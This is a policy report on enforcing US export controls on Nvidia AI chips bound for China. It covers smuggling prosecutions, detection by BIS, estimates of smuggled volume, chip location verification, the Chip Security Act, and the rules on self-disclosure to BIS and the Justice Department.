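President Trump approved H200 sales to China on the day of the announcement. Earlier shipments can still be prosecuted, because courts apply the rules in force when the goods left. But defence lawyers can cite the approval when prosecutors tell a jury how dangerous H200s would be in Chinese hands.

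Prosecutors had brought a smaller case in Florida in November 2025, against Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho and three others. The defendants allegedly used a Tampa company with "Realtor" in its name to buy chips, and sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100s to China in two shipments. The Department of Justice says they knew they needed licences, never applied for any, and received more than $3.89 million from China. Investigators stopped two more shipments, and the government wants to keep 50 H200s that it says the group meant to export.

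### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier is a crime there. In February 2025, its police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three of them with fraud: Aaron Woon and Alan Wei, both Singaporeans, and Li Ming, a Chinese citizen.

The men were charged with misleading server suppliers in 2023 and 2024 about who would use the equipment. K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's law and home affairs minister, said that the servers were worth about $390 million, had come from Dell and Supermicro, and probably contained Nvidia chips. He said they had gone on to Malaysia, but he did not know whether that was their final destination.

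A fraud charge avoids that question. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendants knowingly lied to the supplier, but they don't have to trace the servers to China or show that anyone understood American regulations. The maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as for violating the US export statute. Even so, the court adjourned the case several times in 2025 while police waited for information from abroad.

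The alleged scheme was discovered after an anonymous tip. A lie to a supplier can be hard for outsiders to detect, but employees, business partners and competitors may hear about it.

### What prosecutors have to prove

For the main US export charge, prosecutors have to prove four things:

- The item needed a licence for its destination.
- The defendant exported it, tried to, or agreed with others to do so.
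- Nobody had obtained a licence.
- The defendant acted wilfully.

Prosecutors can usually show easily that a chip was controlled and that its export was unlicensed, because the chip's specifications are public and BIS knows which licences it has granted. Proving that the chip was exported can be hard when the servers have disappeared in China. Prosecutors therefore often charge conspiracy, where the crime is agreeing to export the chips and the maximum sentence is the same.

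The dispute in court is usually over whether the defendant acted wilfully. In *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that a defendant must have known that the conduct was unlawful but need not have known which law it broke. Courts have generally taken a similar approach to export crimes. To be convicted, a smuggler must have known that sending the servers to China was illegal, but need not have heard of total processing performance (TPP).

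Lies are the best evidence that a seller knew an export was illegal. Someone who misunderstood the regulations might fail to get a licence, but would have no reason to forge a lease or fill a warehouse with fake servers. This is probably why most prosecutions so far have been of people who went to great trouble to hide what they were doing. A seller who asked few questions and believed a weak cover story may have sent just as many chips to China, but is much harder to convict.

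Companies are even harder to prosecute, although the legal rule looks strict. Under federal law, a company is responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work if they meant at least partly to benefit the company. Supermicro seems vulnerable under that rule, since the alleged scheme generated as much as $2.5 billion in sales for it. But prosecutors say Liaw and his partners deceived Supermicro's compliance team, and a jury may be reluctant to convict a company that looks like one of the victims. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should also consider how widespread the wrongdoing was, how good the company's compliance programme is and whether the company cooperated.

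Knowledge in a large company is also spread among employees. A salesperson may know that a customer is in a strange hurry, a compliance officer that its lease looks odd, and a shipping clerk that it wants the boxes unmarked. Some courts let prosecutors combine these facts to show what the company knew, but they are more reluctant to infer from them that it meant to break the law. Prosecutors therefore normally need at least one employee who understood the whole plan.

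That is easier in a small company, where the owner may make every decision. Hao Global pleaded guilty alongside its owner. Large companies sometimes plead guilty too. Fortune (2026) notes that Supermicro had broken export rules before. In 2006, when it was much smaller, it admitted a criminal charge over computer parts that ended up in Iran and paid a $150,000 fine.

Prosecutors seldom rely on the export statute alone. Other charges can cover people who never touched the goods, or lies that are easier to prove than the export itself:

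| Charge | What it adds | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the export statute, or conspiring to | Covers attempts and agreements as well as completed exports | 20 years |
| Smuggling goods out of the country | Covers people who buy, hide or move goods that they know are for illegal export | 10 years |
| Conspiracy to smuggle | Covers planning, even if the goods never leave | 5 years |
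| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Covers deceiving officials, for instance with dummy servers | 5 years |
| Filing false export information | Makes the false declaration a crime in itself | 5 years |
| Conspiracy to launder money | Covers payments that finance the smuggling, including those from abroad | 20 years |
| Obstruction | Covers faking or destroying evidence | 5 to 20 years, depending on the offence |

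Liaw, Chang and Shao are each charged with conspiring to violate the export statute, to smuggle and to defraud the United States. Sun originally faced the same three counts, and according to Patel he also pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice.

### When the defendants are abroad

American courts can't start a criminal trial without the defendant. Shao is believed to be in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States and doesn't hand over its own citizens. Chang is a citizen of Taiwan, which also has no extradition treaty with the United States. The charges against them can stay open indefinitely, and either man risks arrest if he travels to a country that would extradite him. Prosecutors can also try to seize any assets within their reach, and BIS can cut off a fugitive's companies from American goods. These penalties may not be very heavy for a Chinese businessman whose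 firm already supplies missile and radar programmes.

Extradition can be difficult even from friendlier countries. Treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and many governments have no law against breaking American chip controls. Fraud is a crime almost everywhere, so evidence that a suspect lied to a supplier may help with extradition as well as conviction.

Prosecutors therefore mostly catch people who live in the United States or visit it. They arrested Sun, a Taiwanese citizen, in California. The customers in China and the people who organise their purchases usually stay free and can look for another supplier. But a helper like Liaw would be hard to replace, because few people can influence which orders a major server maker approves. So the prosecutions could disrupt smuggling more than one would expect from the number of arrests, at least for the largest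 orders.

### Defendants, sentences and seizures

By 17 November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six separate chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). Shao's indictment in December brings the number of people charged, though not necessarily convicted, to at least 18.

The departments said the cases involved billions of dollars' worth of chips, but most of that value comes from a single case. Company-1's purchases from Supermicro make up about five-sixths of the combined value of the Supermicro, EarthMade, Gatekeeper and Florida cases. Enforcement could therefore achieve more in a year with few prosecutions than in a year with many, if one of the few is that large.

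Courts sentence smugglers long after the chips have shipped. By the time a judge sentences Sun, more than two years will have passed since the busiest weeks of the alleged scheme, and Nvidia's customers will have moved on to newer chips.

The government has recovered little compared with what it says went to China. Its largest known seizure in these cases is the $50 million in chips and cash from Operation Gatekeeper. The 50 H200s in Florida would be worth about $1.5 million at an assumed $30,000 each. In the Supermicro and EarthMade cases, most of the servers were gone before anyone was arrested.

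Seizures also do little to discourage smugglers while Chinese buyers pay so much. B300 servers sell in Shenzhen for five to six times their American price, so a smuggler could lose four out of five and still roughly break even, before paying for transport and brokers. Prison is a more serious threat, but only to people prosecutors can reach.

### How the cases began

None of these cases is publicly known to have begun with a report by the company that sold the chips. The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip. The Commerce Department says its own monitoring led it to open the separate Megaspeed investigation in 2024. Prosecutors have not said what started the Supermicro, EarthMade, Gatekeeper or Florida cases.

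One of these cases could still have begun with a seller's report, because investigators often protect their sources. The FBI thanked private-sector partners for their help in the EarthMade case, and one of those partners may have been a supplier. But the Justice Department wants companies to come forward, so it would have good reason to publicise a smuggling case that began that way.

On the day of the arrests, Supermicro said that it "was informed today" of the indictment, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. This suggests that the company had not brought the case to prosecutors itself, though it may have answered investigators' questions before then. Yet its compliance staff had put a hold on Megaspeed more than a year before the arrests and had audited Company-1 in August 2025.

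The Supermicro case supports the argument of *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The company's checks forced the defendants to forge leases and build thousands of fake servers, which gave prosecutors much of their evidence. But the checks failed to stop the shipments because, if the allegations are true, one of the people working to get around them was Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board. Compliance staff could put an order on hold, but Liaw was in a position to get it released, and the export rules did not require the staff to tell BIS why they had been worried.

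## How violations are found, and how many are missed

Companies generally don't have to report suspicions about a customer, so BIS has to look for diverted chips in other ways. It searches shipping records and licence applications, and its officers visit buyers. Banks, informants, journalists and foreign governments also supply leads. These sources have exposed some very large schemes, though usually after the chips had left for China.

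### Shipping records and licences

A company that exports goods from the United States generally has to file an electronic declaration if the goods need a licence or are worth more than $2,500. The exporter states what the goods are, who is buying them and where they are going.

BIS specialists search these declarations for signs of diversion, such as a new company that suddenly buys thousands of servers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes specialists searching millions of records manually and with spreadsheets. Their software could not combine data from different sources or flag risky shipments. One specialist searched the past 12 months of records, while another searched the past five years. The audit covered goods that might have reached Russia or Belarus in 2022 and 2023, but BIS tracks its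 checks on China in the same system.

Better software would find more suspicious patterns, but it can't verify that an exporter has named the real user. Chips that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia don't appear in American export declarations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, therefore wants BIS to require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, reexported or resold. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, approved freight companies and digital waybills, which would be harder to forge than paper ones.

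The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns more about buyers from licence applications, and investigators can compare what they find later with licence conditions, such as a duty to confirm delivery. But a smuggler who can avoid applying will do so, and BIS rarely checks an applicant's story in person. It processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and made 54 pre-licence visits in the fiscal year that ended that September, or roughly one visit for every 560 applications.

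### Visits to buyers

Most end-use checks take place after the goods have arrived. The officer gives one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused or the office was empty.

BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, but few of its checks are in China. In fiscal year 2024, it selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit after shipment, or about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

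BIS objects to comparisons of this kind, with some reason, since most American exports, such as soybeans, pose no national security risk. The share of high-risk shipments that officers check would be a better measure. But when the auditors of the Russia controls asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it ought to check, BIS refused, saying that a target would push officers to rush.

BIS also reports that officers rated 38 of its 676 Russia-related checks in 2022 and 2023 unfavourable and 94 unverified, almost 20% in total. This suggests that BIS chose its targets fairly well and would probably have found more violations if it had done more checks.

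BIS did not always complete its checks or act on the results. Of 642 checks that it approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open at the time of the audit, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 cases with bad results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on the internal watch list that triggers closer scrutiny of future applications. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, and BIS has agreed to monitor its checks more closely. The 23 unchecked shipments were worth only $1.75 million in total, so they can't have included many AI servers.

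The more serious weakness for AI chips is that BIS usually tells the host government or the company before it visits. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly used the warning to prepare their replica servers. Officers would be harder to fool on an unannounced visit, especially if they switched some machines on, but BIS needs the host country's permission to make one. Even when nobody deceives the officers, a visit only establishes where the servers were that day.

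### How many people BIS has

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown quickly since 2024, and the administration wants it to grow much faster. The figures below come from the bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*, and Kessler's congressional testimony (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

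| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Export control officers abroad | 12 (in June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

The 12 officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal year 2025. They averaged about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days, and that time includes travel and paperwork. Doubling the number of officers should allow more checks or more careful ones.

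Investigators in the United States also have more work than they can do properly. In 2025, BIS said that its agents had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, and a case generally takes four or five years to investigate and close. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", though the head of an agency asking for money has an obvious reason to say so. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

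BIS also enforces export controls on goods other than chips. Its investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, and the defendants included people who had sent firearms to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported chip schemes, more than BIS's enforcement budget for 2024.

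### Tips from banks, insiders and allies

American banks have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Since 2022, the Treasury and BIS have asked banks to add key terms to reports that may involve export violations, so that investigators can find these among the more than four million reports that banks and other firms file each year. A bank can notice that the wrong company is paying, as when Malaysian shipping firms sent EarthMade $176 million. But banks don't see where the goods go, so if a genuine cloud company pays for servers and then sends them on to China, the payment looks normal.

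Insiders can describe the plan behind a violation. An anonymous tip started the Singapore fraud case. BIS accepts tips but has no reward programme of its own. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create one and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026), and it then went to the House.

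Supporters of whistleblower rewards want to copy the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The SEC has paid $2.2 billion in rewards since 2011, from which CNAS calculates that tips helped bring in $7–22 billion. At the same rates, someone who reported Applied Materials' violations could have received $25–76 million.

Rewards of this size would give employees of large companies a strong reason to come forward. They would be less useful against a smuggler in Shenzhen, because the whistleblower's reward would be a share of a penalty the smuggler is unlikely to pay. More investigators would also be needed to follow up on the additional tips.

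Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips under US export controls, so dealers advertise them, which makes the trade unusually easy for journalists to find. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. CNAS researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. BIS could hardly observe this market from its own records. But reporters can't subpoena a dealer's suppliers, and dealers may exaggerate their stock to attract customers.

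Engineers who take Chinese hardware apart can identify who made the parts, as they did with the TSMC-made processors in Huawei's Ascend chips. They usually can't tell who ordered the parts or how they got to China.

Allied governments can search warehouses and customs records that American agents can't reach. But they have their own priorities, and countries such as Malaysia want the investment that data centres bring. BIS says recent trade agreements commit several countries to align their controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement.

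Self-disclosure may reveal violations that no outsider would have noticed. But the owner of a smuggling business has little reason to report it to BIS, so self-disclosures are more likely to cover mistakes, careless sales and misconduct by individual employees than schemes organised by a company's leaders.

### How many chips reach China?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled AI chips would enter China illegally that year, or perhaps the low thousands. Its 2025 study put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

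The later CNAS estimate comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large volumes of chips and send some of them to China. CNAS chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and ran the model many times with random values from those ranges. Many of the ranges are based on news reports and dealers' claims, and CNAS calls its data on online listings patchy and probably unreliable.

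Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period up to the end of 2025 and estimates the total in two ways:

- **Diversion.** Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the figure for allegations that might be false or overstated, and raised it for schemes that nobody had discovered. The result was 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
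- **Resale.** Following CNAS, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The result was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two gave a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. If it is roughly right, smuggling has been one of China's main sources of advanced chips.

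The estimate depends heavily on two companies. Supermicro's sales to Company-1 account for half of the alleged volume. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000 H100-equivalents. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. It also treated the two cases as separate, but prosecutors have since alleged that the Supermicro group diverted servers for Megaspeed, so the estimate may count some chips twice.

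Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, also estimated smuggling for 2025. His estimate and the CNAS figure for 2024 add up to 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three sets of figures are not independent, so their similarity offers limited reassurance. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its resale estimate. If dealers lied to the same few reporters in 2024, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

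### What share do investigators catch?

Dividing the chips in charged cases by the estimated total gives a rough detection rate. Epoch AI's combined total is a poor choice for this calculation because one of its two parts, the diversion estimate, already assumes a detection rate. The middle assumption is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the result would partly reflect that assumption. The resale estimate avoids this problem.

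The volume of chips in charged cases is uncertain too. A low count is about 41,000 H100-equivalents. From the Supermicro case, it includes only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate. EarthMade adds perhaps 8,500, if each server held eight chips as fast as an H100. Operation Gatekeeper, the Florida case and a California case against ALX Solutions together add about 3,500.

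A high count includes everything Company-1 bought and the servers in Singapore's fraud case, for a total of about 169,000.

| Chips in charged cases | If smugglers moved 230,000 | If they moved 700,000 | If they moved 2.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low count (41,000) | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| High count (169,000) | 73% | 24% | 7% |

The middle column suggests that prosecutors have brought charges over roughly 5% to 25% of the smuggled computing power. But the full range, from 2% to 73%, is too wide to tell whether enforcement is failing or working fairly well. The 73% figure is unlikely because public allegations alone exceed 230,000.

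The estimates also depend heavily on the Supermicro case. Without it, the high count would fall to about 28,000 and the middle estimate would fall from 24% to 4%. Investigators may know of other schemes they have not yet made public, so the share detected could be higher than the share charged.

These rates measure how much smuggling investigators eventually discover, not how much they prevent. Catching one repeat smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments, but the chips from those shipments remain in China.

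### Finding a chip by timing its replies

With location verification, officials could learn much sooner that a chip has moved. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km. Since the signal has to go there and back:

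maximum distance in km = 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Using 300 instead of 200 is cautious because a smuggler might have a radio or satellite link that is faster than fibre. The time the chip spends signing only means that the chip is closer than the formula suggests, so it doesn't weaken the proof.

Suppose that a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away.

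| Reply time | Maximum distance | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | Yes, but it could also be in Johor on a slow connection |

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could result from network traffic, a roundabout cable route or a deliberate delay rather than distance. Officials could treat repeated slow replies as a reason to visit, but they would need other evidence to bring a case.

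The method needs enough servers in the right places. A data centre in northern Vietnam might be only 100 km from China, so a reply would have to arrive in under 0.7 milliseconds to rule out a move across the border. Ordinary network equipment can add more delay than that.

A smuggler can't make a signal from Shenzhen arrive sooner than the distance allows, but might extract the chip's secret key and put it in a computer in Johor that responds in the chip's place. Smugglers could also keep chips offline. A missing response would be suspicious if the owner had agreed to regular checks, but it wouldn't show where the chips had gone. A chip's location also doesn't identify its user, so timing can't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Johor through a shell company.

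*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. That is good evidence that it can work, but it doesn't establish how well it would work across millions of chips whose owners might want to defeat it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the tracking bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

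Chipmakers have a stronger argument about trust. Nvidia has warned that hackers could exploit any hidden control built into its chips, and foreign customers may suspect that a tracking feature does more than track. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

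The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports tracking, says timing checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. A timing check reveals very little, because the chip only has to sign a random number and its owner has already declared its location. Independent experts could inspect the software to confirm this. Chinese officials might still object, but the main target is smuggled chips, and checks in Malaysia don't need Beijing's approval.

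### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some way of checking where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges.

On 8 December 2026, negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the bill, but Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress would probably pass the new controls within days.

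The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved is more flexible than the tracking mandate news reports often describe. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that Commerce could choose timing checks, periodic audits at the buyer's site or another method. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed an American company to certify that it still controlled all its chips. Smugglers could prepare for announced audits by setting up dummy servers. Rehman argues that audits should be random or at very short notice.

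The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the Senate's original bill. The requirement would apply to new exports, so it would do little about the chips already in China.

The act could also make BIS less dependent on voluntary reports. The Senate bill would require licence holders to tell Commerce if a chip had been diverted, tampered with or moved from its licensed location, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a similar duty for chipmakers in the version the House committee approved.

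A company can easily evade a duty to report diversion if it can avoid learning that diversion has occurred. Regular timing checks would make that harder, because a chipmaker whose records showed 1,000 chips in Johor failing every check could not easily claim it hadn't noticed.

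## The rules on reporting one's own violations

Until Congress requires disclosure, a company that discovers its own export violation can usually choose whether to report it. It can report to BIS, to the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) or to both. Each agency sets its own terms for leniency, so a report that qualifies with one may not qualify with the other.

Suppose a server maker in California sells 25 servers with H200 chips, together worth $10 million, to a company in Singapore. Months later, a compliance officer learns that the buyer's parent company is in Shenzhen. The sale therefore needed a licence, and nobody had applied for one. The officer doesn't yet know whether the sales team made an honest mistake or knew about the parent company when it made the sale.

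### Reporting to BIS

Section 764.5 of the EAR, *Voluntary self-disclosure*, sets out how a company reports its own violations to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement. The company can get credit only if its report arrives before any US agency has both learned of the violation from another source and opened an inquiry, so a tip that nobody has followed up doesn't disqualify the company. To get credit, the company's senior managers must also know about the report and authorise it.

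BIS handles minor and significant violations separately. Minor ones include records lost in a flood and small errors in export declarations. A company sends a short account of these and can combine a quarter's worth in one report. BIS generally replies within 60 days with either a warning letter or notice that it will take no action.

A significant violation takes much more work:

1. The company notifies BIS as soon as possible, with a brief description of what it suspects.
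2. It reviews its exports for other violations. BIS recommends going back five years.
3. Within 180 days of the first notice, it sends BIS a full account. This must identify everyone involved and come with supporting documents, such as invoices and internal memos. A company official certifies that it is true, and a false statement is a further violation.
4. BIS investigates. It may then close the case, send a warning letter, negotiate a settlement, bring charges or refer the matter to the Justice Department.

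If the company meets the 180-day deadline, BIS treats everything in the full account, including violations discovered during the review, as if the company had reported it on the day of the first notice. The server maker can therefore secure its credit before it knows how bad the problem is. BIS can extend the deadline, but may ask the company in return to pause the statute of limitations, which gives BIS more time to bring a case.

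It isn't obvious which procedure applies to an honest mistake with AI chips. Under section 764.5, a violation is significant if it involves the factors in section III(A) of BIS's penalty guidelines, which covers wilful and reckless conduct. BIS's guidance page *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* asks companies that send a short account to explain why sections III.A to III.C don't apply, and those sections also cover managers' awareness and harm to national security. If the server maker's sales team was only slightly careless, the sale could count as minor under the regulation but probably not under the guidance. BIS tells companies that are unsure to use the procedure for significant violations, which seems the safer choice for anyone selling advanced chips.

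Knowing about a violation also restricts what the company may do next. Without BIS's permission, nobody may service, repair, store or transfer goods they know were exported unlawfully. If the server maker had a maintenance contract with the Singaporean buyer and sent a technician to replace a failed chip, it would commit a second violation, this time knowingly. It can ask BIS for permission when it reports the sale, and it need only notify BIS to bring the servers back to the United States. A seller who has a long-term relationship with the customer therefore has a practical reason to report, but a dealer who never expects to see the goods again does not.

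### When a company decides to keep quiet

Until 2024, under section 764.5, a company that found a violation and didn't report it lost the credit for reporting but was not otherwise penalized for its silence. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, treats a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can increase the penalty. Such a decision can also lead BIS to bring a case instead of sending a warning letter. BIS argued that silence can add to the harm, because officials who don't know about a violation can't limit the damage.

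BIS also deleted a note in its penalty guidelines under which failing to report a violation did not count as concealment. A company that doesn't report a violation still commits no offence by staying silent, unless another rule requires it to report.

The aggravating factor applies only if a company found the violation and chose not to report it, so it could discourage some companies from looking, as a duty to report could. BIS's guidelines partly address this by also counting it against a company if managers were wilfully blind or should reasonably have known what was happening. But BIS may find it harder to prove what managers should have known than to produce an internal audit that they read and ignored.

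The 2024 rule also rewards companies for reporting other people's violations. If the server maker tells BIS about a suspicious customer and BIS brings a case as a result, BIS can give the server maker credit in a later case against it. This could be useful in the chip trade, where sellers often notice strange orders.

### How BIS calculates the penalty

BIS starts from a base penalty and then adjusts it. Under its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, the base penalty depends on whether the company reported the violation and whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious and calling for a strong response. The director of the Office of Export Enforcement decides whether a case is egregious, based mainly on whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much the violation harmed the aims of the controls.

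The base penalty can't exceed the statutory maximum, which for the $10 million sale is twice its value, or $20 million. The four possible base penalties are:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| **The company reported it** | Up to half the transaction value: $5 million | Up to half the statutory maximum: $10 million |
| **BIS learned of it another way** | Up to the transaction value: $10 million | Up to the statutory maximum: $20 million |

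Reporting halves the upper limit in both columns. But a company that reports an egregious violation faces the same limit as one that fails to report an ordinary violation, so the director's decision on whether a violation is egregious can affect the limit as much as reporting does.

AI chip cases are at particular risk of being judged egregious because of the harm test, in which BIS considers how sensitive the item is and whether it would have presumed denial of a licence application. BIS presumes denial for H200s going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but not for those going to the parent in Shenzhen. If the server maker had sold to the parent, it could have asked for a lower penalty on the grounds that BIS would probably have approved the sale.

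There is also some doubt about whether failing to disclose a violation can help make a case egregious. The guidelines give substantial weight to Factor D, which they describe as "individual characteristics", such as a company's size and record. In 2024, BIS made failure to disclose the new Factor D and moved individual characteristics to Factor E, but it did not update this passage. BIS probably still intends the passage to refer to individual characteristics.

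Each of the four figures caps only the starting point for a penalty, which BIS can then raise or lower within the statutory maximum. A company that reported could therefore, in theory, pay more than a similar company that didn't. BIS stresses that its guidelines give companies no right to a settlement or to a particular discount. In less serious cases, it can impose a suspended denial order instead of a fine, which lets the company keep its export privileges if it meets conditions such as training its staff.

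Before September 2024, BIS capped the base penalty in non-egregious cases at $125,000 if the company had reported the violation and $250,000 if it hadn't. For a $10 million sale, the limit is now $5 million if the company reports the violation and $10 million if it doesn't. Reporting therefore lowers the limit by $5 million instead of $125,000, but the limit for a company that reports is 40 times higher than before. BIS thought the old caps were too low to deter violations in large deals. A company that reported a $100 million sale faced a base penalty of at most $125,000, less than the price of a single AI server. The limit for that sale is now $50 million.

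BIS also removed the percentage discounts it had published for some mitigating factors, such as up to 25% for a first violation. BIS said the discounts had led companies to expect reductions they were not entitled to. BIS can now take better account of unusual facts, but a company deciding whether to report is less able to predict its penalty. As of late August 2026, BIS had not changed these rules since 2024.

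### Reporting to the Justice Department

On 10 March 2026, the Justice Department adopted a single policy on self-disclosure for all corporate crimes except antitrust offences. On 30 March, its National Security Division (NSD) issued guidance on applying the policy to national security cases, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ National Security Division issues guidance on voluntary self-disclosures* (2026). Companies should send reports of possible criminal export violations to a dedicated NSD inbox. A good-faith report to another part of the Justice Department, such as a local US attorney's office, can still count as self-disclosure.

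The main reward is a declination, in which prosecutors decide not to charge the company. Under DOJ's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will decline a case if it meets four conditions:

- The company voluntarily reported the misconduct.
- It fully cooperated with the investigation.
- It fixed the problems that led to the misconduct, promptly and appropriately.
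- There were no aggravating circumstances.

The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate any victims. If the server maker made a $2 million profit on the sale to Singapore, it would pay at least that much even if prosecutors declined the case, and BIS could also fine it.

Full cooperation means handing over the relevant facts and documents, except those protected by legal privilege. The company should also warn prosecutors before it does anything that might interfere with their investigation. For example, prosecutors might want to question the server maker's sales team before the company does.

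#### What counts as voluntary and timely

The company must report before the Justice Department knows about the misconduct and before there is an imminent threat that it will come out, according to the National Law Review. It must also report reasonably promptly after discovering the misconduct. AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that the company must show that it was prompt.

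The policy doesn't say how many days are reasonable, and past cases offer little help. Corporate Compliance Insights looked at nine cases where companies got credit for timely reporting and found a measurable reporting period in only two. In one, the company reported within three months of identifying possible misconduct and within hours of confirming it. In the other, the company told the government within two weeks of its board finding out. If the server maker took six months to investigate before reporting, it would have little basis for predicting whether prosecutors would consider its report prompt.

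A report also isn't voluntary if the company already had a legal duty to make it. This could matter if Congress passes the Chip Security Act with a duty to report diverted chips. Officials would hear about more diversions, but a company that made a required report might no longer qualify for a declination.

#### The 120-day rule

The policy makes an exception for companies whose own employees go to the government first. Suppose a salesperson tells the server maker's legal department about the Singapore deal on 1 February 2027 and writes to the Justice Department the next day. Prosecutors would then know about the sale before the company reported it, which would normally rule out a declination. Under the exception, the company can still get one if it reports by 1 June.

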